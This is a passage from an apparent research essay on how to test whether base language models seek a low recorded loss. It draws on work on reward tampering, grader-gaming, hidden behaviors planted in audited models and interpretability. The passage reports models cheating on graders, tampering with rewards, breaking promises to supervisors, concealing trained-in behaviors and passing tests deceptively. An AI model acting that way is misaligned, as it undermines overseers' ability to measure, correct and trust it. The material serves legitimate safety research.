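A model might exploit a flawed checker without changing it, or it might alter the checker or the number it stores. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) restricts "tampering" to inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and excludes "gaming" a reward function. Under this definition, writing hash signs to exploit the bug in the logbook checker is gaming, while replacing the grading function in the Python exercises is tampering.

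Ordinary pretraining gives the network no way to tamper with its loss. The network outputs a list of probabilities, and the training program uses them only as numbers in a formula. Nothing runs the output as a command, so the network can change the stored loss only by predicting the text better or worse. A software bug could in principle make tampering possible. Everitt and his co-authors mention versions of Super Mario in which certain sequences of ordinary moves let a player run arbitrary code. But a network that has only processed documents would have to discover such a bug without seeing the program or any result of its attempts.

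A model is much more likely to have a way to exploit its grader if it can run code on the machine that scores it. Whether it would do so depends on which of the three aims described earlier it has.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

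They then consider an agent that judges every possible future by its current reward function. By that standard, changing the reward with the tiles doesn't make a future better unless the change affects what ends up in the goal area. If the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its later actions will follow the current one, it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles. In the example, the user then corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds.

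A predictor that seeks a low recorded loss resembles the agent that maximizes received reward, while one that seeks a good score on the actual text resembles the agent that judges by a fixed function. The second predictor aims to make −ln *q*(*y*) small, and replacing the recorded loss with zero does not change *q*(*y*). It might still have reason to change the text so that *y* becomes easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues treat changes to a reward function's input as a separate form of tampering, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an example.

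| Opening | Data-modeler | Seeks a low record | Seeks a good score on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change the stored loss | No reason to use it | Sets the loss to zero | No reason to use it |
| Can change the next token | No reason to use it | Makes the token predictable | Makes the token predictable |

The table assumes that the record has no further effects. If developers keep whichever model has the lowest recorded loss, a model with some other goal, such as the paperclip model, might tamper with the record so that developers keep it. A system whose goal is accurate prediction over a long run might do the same, or might protect the record if tampering would lead to worse training. The cutting procedure described earlier can distinguish these systems from one that seeks a low record for its own sake.

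*Reward Tampering Problems*, by Everitt and his co-authors, is about agents that by definition optimize a reward signal. It sets aside whether training with rewards produces such an agent.

### Two tests for tampering

Hubinger and colleagues list several markers of agentic behavior, two of which concern tampering. In the "embeddedness" test, the experimenter tells the model that outputting a garbage string will modify the computer it runs on and give it more of something it may care about, then checks whether the model outputs the string. In the "logical control" test, the experimenter tells the model that its own output will determine how good that output is judged to be, then asks a question too hard for it to answer well. A model that rates its answer too highly may be seeking a high rating.

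The first test can work on a base model if it offers the model a low recorded loss. Suppose that, according to a header on the logbook page, the program will store a loss of zero for the next entry if the model gives a certain meaningless string at least half of its probability. Otherwise the usual log loss applies. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.898. Moving half the probability to the string adds ln 2, or 0.693, if the header is false. A system that seeks a low recorded loss should therefore move the probability only if it assigns the header more than about a 44 percent chance of being true.

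The experimenter can greatly reduce the loss risked by trying the string by requiring that it get only 1 percent of the probability. Trying it then adds just 0.01 nats if the announcement is false, so it is worth trying if the announcement has more than about a 1.1 percent chance of being true. This largely avoids the problem of models that distrust their prompts. A system that seeks a good score on the text should still refuse the offer, because the keeper won't have written the string and any probability given to it is wasted.

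Mentioning a string in a prompt makes a language model more likely to repeat it, whether or not the model seeks low loss. As in the test with announced scoring rules, the experimenter therefore needs a control header that contains the same string but describes it as clearing a different model's record.

For the second test, the experimenter could ask a model to predict a random three-digit number and then write down the loss it deserves, promising that the program will store whatever it writes. If every number is equally likely, an honest entry is about 6.80, the natural logarithm of 900. A system that seeks a low recorded loss should write 0. But a base model may also write a low figure because the people it imitates give themselves generous marks, so the experimenter should compare its entry with one it writes for another model and with what people write in the same position.

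Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing models with people on all their markers, since a predictor that imitates an agent will show many of them too. If a model shows a marker much more strongly than people do, it is probably not just predicting a person, though it could be predicting a more agentic character. They also warn that all these tests look only at behavior. A deceptive model could give whatever answers would keep it from being caught, so passing the tests can't establish that a model is safe. A model also should not have been trained on the tests, because it could learn the expected answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

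METR raises a similar concern about cheating. It is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for its developers to detect and report it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Højmark et al. also warn that training against misbehavior may change only what a model believes its grader rewards.

### Why results from agents say little about base models

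Most of this evidence comes from models trained with rewards for their own responses. Unlike pretraining on fixed text, this training reinforces outputs according to the scores they receive. A tendency to seek high scores could therefore arise entirely in post-training, even if the base model only modeled its data.

The o3 checkpoints point in this direction, because the grader gap increased during reinforcement learning. They don't show how large the gap was before that training began, since even the earliest checkpoint the researchers tested came from the reinforcement-learning run. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b's gap of 33 points can't serve as a baseline either, because that model had also gone through post-training.

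Seeking a grader's approval is also a different goal from seeking low prediction loss. A model that seeks approval for its code has no particular reason to seek low cross-entropy loss, and may write programs to which a base model would assign very low probability. Conversely, a base model that did seek low prediction loss might lose that tendency in post-training, or keep it without ever cheating on a coding test. Hu and colleagues did find more cheating in models without post-training, but only after training them on documents that described Claude as a cheater. A predictor that models its data would be expected to cheat more after that training.

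One of Hubinger and colleagues' open questions suggests a more direct comparison. For each thing a post-trained model does, they ask whether some prompt would make its base model do the same. If a prompt that describes a cheating programmer makes the base model exploit tests in the same ways and about as often, post-training may have done little more than make the model act as if it always had that prompt. If no prompt does, the behavior probably developed in post-training, and the base model would have to be tested separately.

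## What experiments and internal evidence can show

Testing a base model for loss-seeking requires giving it information about how its predictions are scored, and there is no agreed way to do this. Unlike an assistant trained to follow instructions, a base model treats an instruction as the beginning of a document and predicts the rest.

The difficulties with the hidden-incentives test also apply here. If the experimenter puts the information in a prompt, the model may only imitate. If the experimenter trains the model with rewards, the training may create the tendency. The experimenter could also train the model on documents that describe the scoring, but would then have to find out whether the model believes them.

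### A description of the scoring is also evidence

In the test with announced rules, a header on a lighthouse logbook gave the rule for scoring the next entry, and the model's probability for "storm" was 0.10. Suppose people write headers about storms mostly on pages about bad weather, so such a header is three times as likely when the next entry is "storm" as when it is anything else. By Bayes' rule, a data-modeler should raise its estimate from 0.10 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. A loss-seeker also reports 0.25 if it treats the header as no evidence about the weather but believes that the loss on "storm" entries is tripled.

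With the control header from that test, which applies the rule to another model, the data-modeler still gives 0.25, while the loss-seeker goes back to 0.10. This separates the two only if both headers are equally good evidence of a storm. Hu and colleagues took similar care with their two collections of documents about Claude. Both used words related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so the difference between the resulting models probably came from what the documents claimed rather than their topic.

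### Characters who want high scores

Even paired headers don't rule out imitation. A base model has read many stories and news reports about AI systems that chase scores, and it may treat the logbook page as part of such a story, in which a language model reads the header and fills in the entry. That character would write "storm" when the rule applies to itself but not when it applies to another model. A data-modeler that predicts the character can therefore write the same entries as a loss-seeker.

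Suppose a data-modeler thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such a character writes the next entry, and that the character always writes "storm" when storms count extra. Otherwise the keeper writes it. The data-modeler reports 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. A loss-seeker that gives the header a 2.5 percent chance of being true reports the same number if storms count 100 times. The two respond differently when the experimenter changes the factor:

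| How many times "storm" counts | Data-modeler that may be predicting a character | Loss-seeker that mostly doubts the header |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

Real results would be less clear. A character in a story might be more tempted by a factor of 1,000 than by a factor of 10, so the data-modeler's numbers would rise too. A loss-seeker might treat the larger factor as less plausible, which would flatten its response.

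Hubinger and colleagues recommend a comparison with people, which can help here too. The experimenter can show the same page to a few hundred people, ask them to continue it, and count how many write "storm". If 28 percent do, a model's probability of 0.28 needs no further explanation.

Varying the kind of document also helps. Characters belong to particular kinds of text, so if a model responds to its scoring in recipes, court records and source code as well as in logbooks, it is less likely to be imitating a character. An invented language, suggested earlier for the hidden-incentives game, would be a stronger test, because no one has written about a schemer in it. The experimenter would have to confirm that the model understands the language and doesn't connect it to familiar stories. A capable model probably could make that connection, since it has to translate the description of the scoring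 to use it.

Some tests need no description. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences of 20,000 letters, made up of F, Q and V, from artificial processes that they had mostly designed for the study. The models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. An experimenter could use such sequences for the earlier test that compares equally rare tokens leading to easy and hard text. Q and V could each follow F 1% of the time, with a fixed pattern after Q and random letters after V. A data-modeler should give each letter a probability of 0.01 after F. A system that steers toward predictable text should favor Q, and the sequence contains no personas for it to imitate. Swapping the letters' roles would control for any preference for one letter itself.

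### How strongly text about AI shapes behavior

The imitation problem would matter less if text about AI had little effect on what models do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured this effect by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text. The researchers varied only the material about AI, removing most of it for one model and adding synthetic documents for two others. In these documents, about 1 percent of the total, AI systems face high-stakes decisions and either behave well or misbehave.

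They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good action and a bad one. The bad action would serve many possible goals, for example by helping an AI avoid shutdown. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an AI assistant. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers wrote no documents for the rest. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

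| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents added in which AI misbehaves | 51% | 40% |
| Documents added in which AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behavior had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover and partly persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had been trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

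The fall from 45 to 9 percent doesn't establish that the model acquired better goals, because either a data-modeler or a loss-seeker would be expected to produce it. Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" persona will behave. A data-modeler trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI should predict that the assistant in the next scenario will behave well too. A loss-seeker should give the same answer, because if the training text usually continues with the good action, predicting the bad one would raise its loss.

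The experiment by Tice and colleagues shows how large the imitation effect can be. Changing about 1 percent of the training text moved the models' choices by 36 percentage points, so a difference of a few points in a test for loss-seeking could easily come from text about AI in a model's training data. The exact sizes are uncertain because each model was trained only once. The scenarios were also simple two-way choices, a format also used in the models' training.

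The same approach could help measure the confound. An experimenter could pretrain two models on separate collections of documents that explain equally well how training computes a loss. In the first collection, language models go to great lengths to lower their loss, and in the second they ignore it. If only the first model responds to announced scoring rules, the response probably comes from imitating AI characters. If both respond equally, imitation is a poor explanation. Removing all discussion of AI would be less useful, because a loss-seeker trained on the remaining text might not know enough about its loss to act on it.

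### Beliefs taught through documents

Researchers can also train the model on documents instead of putting the announcement in its prompt, as in the o3 experiments described earlier. A model might distrust its prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, that it might recognize a stated grader preference as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users over graders because graders would reward that choice.

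In the researchers' test of promises, a late checkpoint broke its promise to a supervisor 87 percent of the time after training on documents in which graders reward completing the task, and 9 percent after training on documents in which graders reward honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. After training on either collection, the earlier checkpoint broke its promise much less often than it had originally. The researchers suspect this happened because all the documents made honesty more prominent. Comparing a trained model only with its original version would not have separated this effect from a response to what the graders reward.

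The method depends on whether the model believes the documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that it does. It argues that checking an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking any other, and that the model may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), consistency between documents and clear repetition of the claim matter most for implanting a belief. Realism matters much less, and replacing fictional institutions with well-known ones made little difference.

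Beliefs a model learns from training documents seem firmer than beliefs it takes from a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact with a model trained to accept facts stated in its prompt. Training a model to accept prompted facts worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs did not hold up when a user pushed back over several turns. Even beliefs learned from documents may have limited influence on other behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that they don't protect a model against the broader misalignment that can follow from reward hacking. Its tests of belief include practical tasks, questions about the claim's consequences, and debates, which are harder to pass than a multiple-choice question.

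For a base model, an experimenter could write one set of documents stating that the training program counts storms triple and another stating that it counts calm days triple. The documents should not describe how models respond to these rules, or the model could learn the response by imitation. They also should not suggest that either kind of weather is more common.

### Looking for goals that someone planted

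A model with some other goal might recognize any of these tests and answer as a data-modeler would. Researchers can measure how well testers cope with such concealment by giving them models with deliberately planted hidden behaviors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behavior with either demonstrations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess.

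A language model acting as investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if at least one was correct. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many different openings of texts for the target to complete outside the chat format. In 2025, Marks and co-authors had used a simpler form of text completion, along with a technique that prompts a model to write the user's next message. The idea is that a model may reveal, when writing as someone else, what it has learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

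Text completion is promising here because a base model does nothing else. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on demonstrations, it gave only modest gains, which mostly disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. Tools that read or changed the models' internal states helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and made almost no difference on the corresponding demonstration-trained models.

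Loss-seeking would be harder to find than most of these behaviors. Investigators usually discovered flattery just by talking to the model, because it flattered people in ordinary conversation. A loss-seeker's continuations of ordinary text would look exactly like a data-modeler's, so an investigator would have to think of changing the scoring, or of letting the output affect the text, before seeing any difference.

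### Models built to be of each kind

The tests described so far have unknown error rates, because nobody knows which base models, if any, seek low loss. The design proposed below is meant to measure those rates on small models, chosen so that testers can check whether each one seeks low loss.

The builders would train several small networks on artificial logbooks. Each logbook begins with a header that specifies a scoring rule and the network it applies to.

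| Network | How to train it |
|---|---|
| Data-modeler | On the log loss, whatever rule the header gives |
| Loss-seeker | On the loss that the header specifies |
| Imitator | On the log loss, with some logbooks by a character who writes whatever scores best |
| Concealer | Like the loss-seeker, but on the plain log loss when a mark shows that the page is a test |

The builders would then match the networks on log loss under an ordinary header, perhaps to within 0.001 nats. They should also match the networks separately on rare entries, because a large difference in loss there hardly affects the average.

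A network trained on the header's loss might just learn a separate response to each header, without representing a loss. To check, the builders can freeze the parameters and give the network a rule that was not used in training. If training used factors up to 10 for "calm" and "storm", the new header could count "swell" 20 times. With beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best report for "swell" is 6/6.7, or about 0.90. A network that reports this has at least learned something general about how scores and beliefs combine.

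Other researchers would try to classify the networks without seeing their labels. A test that flagged the imitator as often as the loss-seeker would be useless on a base model, even if it detected loss-seeking well. Results on the concealer would show how much a test depends on the model not recognizing the test.

Even if the experiment gave a good result, these networks would still differ from real base models. The artificial loss-seeker learned to read scoring rules because its training rewarded this. Ordinary pretraining never does, so a loss-seeker that arose there might work quite differently. The networks would also be too small to understand a rule explained in English. Builders could repeat the experiment on copies of an existing base model, trained in the same ways, but the copies would share whatever tendencies that model already had.

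### What each hypothesis predicts inside the network

Behavioral tests are difficult partly because the same output can have different causes. Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Under both hypotheses, the activations should include an estimate of what comes next. A loss-seeker also needs a representation of how the program will score its output, and that representation has to affect the output.

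The test for loss-seeking is whether changing the model's representation of the scoring would change its next-token probabilities when its estimate of the text stays the same. Finding a concept of loss in the network is not enough, since a large model probably has one whether it seeks low loss or models its data.

### Belief states

The estimates are the best-studied part. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, artificial processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. A predictor receives only the tokens, so the best it can do is track the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities are called its belief state.

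One of their examples is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins in the middle and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", it is equally likely that the 0 was the random digit and another 0 follows, or that the 1 was the random digit and another 1 follows. After either pair, the next digit is 0 with probability 0.5. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01", while following "10" it is 1 with probability 0.75. A predictor that remembered only its next-digit probabilities would lose this difference and make worse predictions later.

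Shai and colleagues tested whether a linear formula could recover the belief state from a transformer's activations. For one process, the correct belief states form an intricate fractal pattern when plotted, and the same pattern appeared in the activations. For another process, several belief states imply the same next-token probabilities, but the network represented them differently. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between the correct belief states closely (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31).

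These transformers were tiny, the processes had three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updated its beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small one-layer transformer in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, but a transformer's attention layer processes earlier tokens in parallel. They found that each earlier token contributed its own correction to the belief, and that the corrections became weaker with distance. In one case, their theory predicted that a token's weight would fall to 55 percent of its previous value with each step back, and the trained network closely matched this prediction. A later part of the network then turned the combined corrections into something close to the full Bayesian answer.

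Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models with up to about 9 billion parameters, using the sequences of F, Q and V. Across 40 processes, linear formulas recovered the belief states with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the activations for the last ten letters with those for a different belief state, the model's predictions shifted to fit the new belief. In later layers, the altered predictions were about as accurate for the new belief as the original predictions had been for the old one. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

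These results are good evidence that networks trained on next-token prediction can track the hidden state of the process that generated a text, at least for simple processes. They aren't evidence for data-modeling over loss-seeking, because a loss-seeker needs the same belief state to work out which output has the lowest expected loss. In terms of the formula from the definitions, the experiments found the beliefs but did not examine how the system uses them to choose its output.

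Balcells and colleagues also found that, for most combinations of model and process, a formula applied to the model's activations gave better predictions than the model's own output. Seeking low loss doesn't explain this gap, because outputting the better predictions would have lowered the loss. The gap also doesn't necessarily mean that the model had computed better predictions than it output, since the formula was fitted to the true probabilities and may have combined information that the network never combined.

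### Neurons that regulate confidence

Another finding looks more like evidence that the predictor seeks low loss. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons hardly favor any token over another. They increase the size of the network's final activations in directions that have almost no direct effect on the output. A normalization step then scales all the activations down, which shrinks the differences between the tokens' raw scores and spreads the probabilities more evenly.

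Suppose a network is about to give 0.98 to one token and 0.02 to another, and an entropy neuron halves the difference between their scores. The probabilities become 0.875 and 0.125. The loss then rises from 0.02 to 0.13 if the more likely token comes next, and falls from 3.91 to 2.08 if the other one does. The change lowers the average loss if the less likely token comes next more than about 6 percent of the time.

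Stolfo and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-2 Small. One neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. The neuron was especially active when a passage repeated earlier text, where the model becomes very confident. Capping the neuron's activity at its usual level in such passages reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent. They also found neurons that move the model's predictions toward or away from each token's overall frequency.

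They call the first neuron's role a hedging mechanism, which describes its effect on the loss. A predictor that models its data would also need this mechanism if the rest of its network tended to be overconfident. When the network would otherwise assign a probability of 0.98 to predictions that are right only 88 percent of the time, the neuron's adjustment makes the estimate more accurate. Because the neuron lowers the loss, training would strengthen it in either kind of predictor. It can work without any information about how a program scores the output.

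The neuron's response to a change in scoring would be more informative. If the score were plain accuracy on sampled tokens, spreading the probabilities would be a mistake, so a loss-seeker that was told of this rule and believed it should switch the hedging off, while a data-modeler should leave it on. The neuron affects all tokens alike, so it could not produce the response to a rule that gives extra weight only to storms.

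### An intervention that would count for more

Stolfo and colleagues' method suggests a better experiment. They fixed a neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss, then did the same while also holding the normalization step constant. For entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared the second time, so that part must have passed through normalization.

A researcher could use the same method to trace how information about scoring affects the output. In a data-modeler, this information can change the output only by changing what the model expects the text to contain. In a loss-seeker, it should also change the output when that expectation stays the same. To test this, the researcher would replace the model's representation of the ordinary rule with its representation of the triple rule for "storm", while holding its estimate for "storm" at 0.10. A data-modeler should still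 output 0.10, and a loss-seeker should output 0.25.

Holding constant what the model expects to come next would control for imitation more directly than changing the prompt can. If a data-modeler is predicting a character who chases scores, its expectation includes that character's likely answer, so holding the expectation constant should block the effect of imitation but not that of loss-seeking. To check that the shift depends on the model's own scoring, the researcher should still insert random changes of the same size, and the representation of a rule that applies to another model.

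The estimate is hard to find. Near the end of a network, it may be almost the same as the output, and holding the wrong activations constant could block a loss-seeker's response too. If the researcher held only the estimate of what the keeper would write, imitation could still affect the output. Balcells and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because a belief state also determines the next-token probabilities, so changing one usually changes the other. Researchers would do well to try the method first on the small models built to be of each kind, to check whether it separates the imitator from the loss-seeker before relying on it in a base model.
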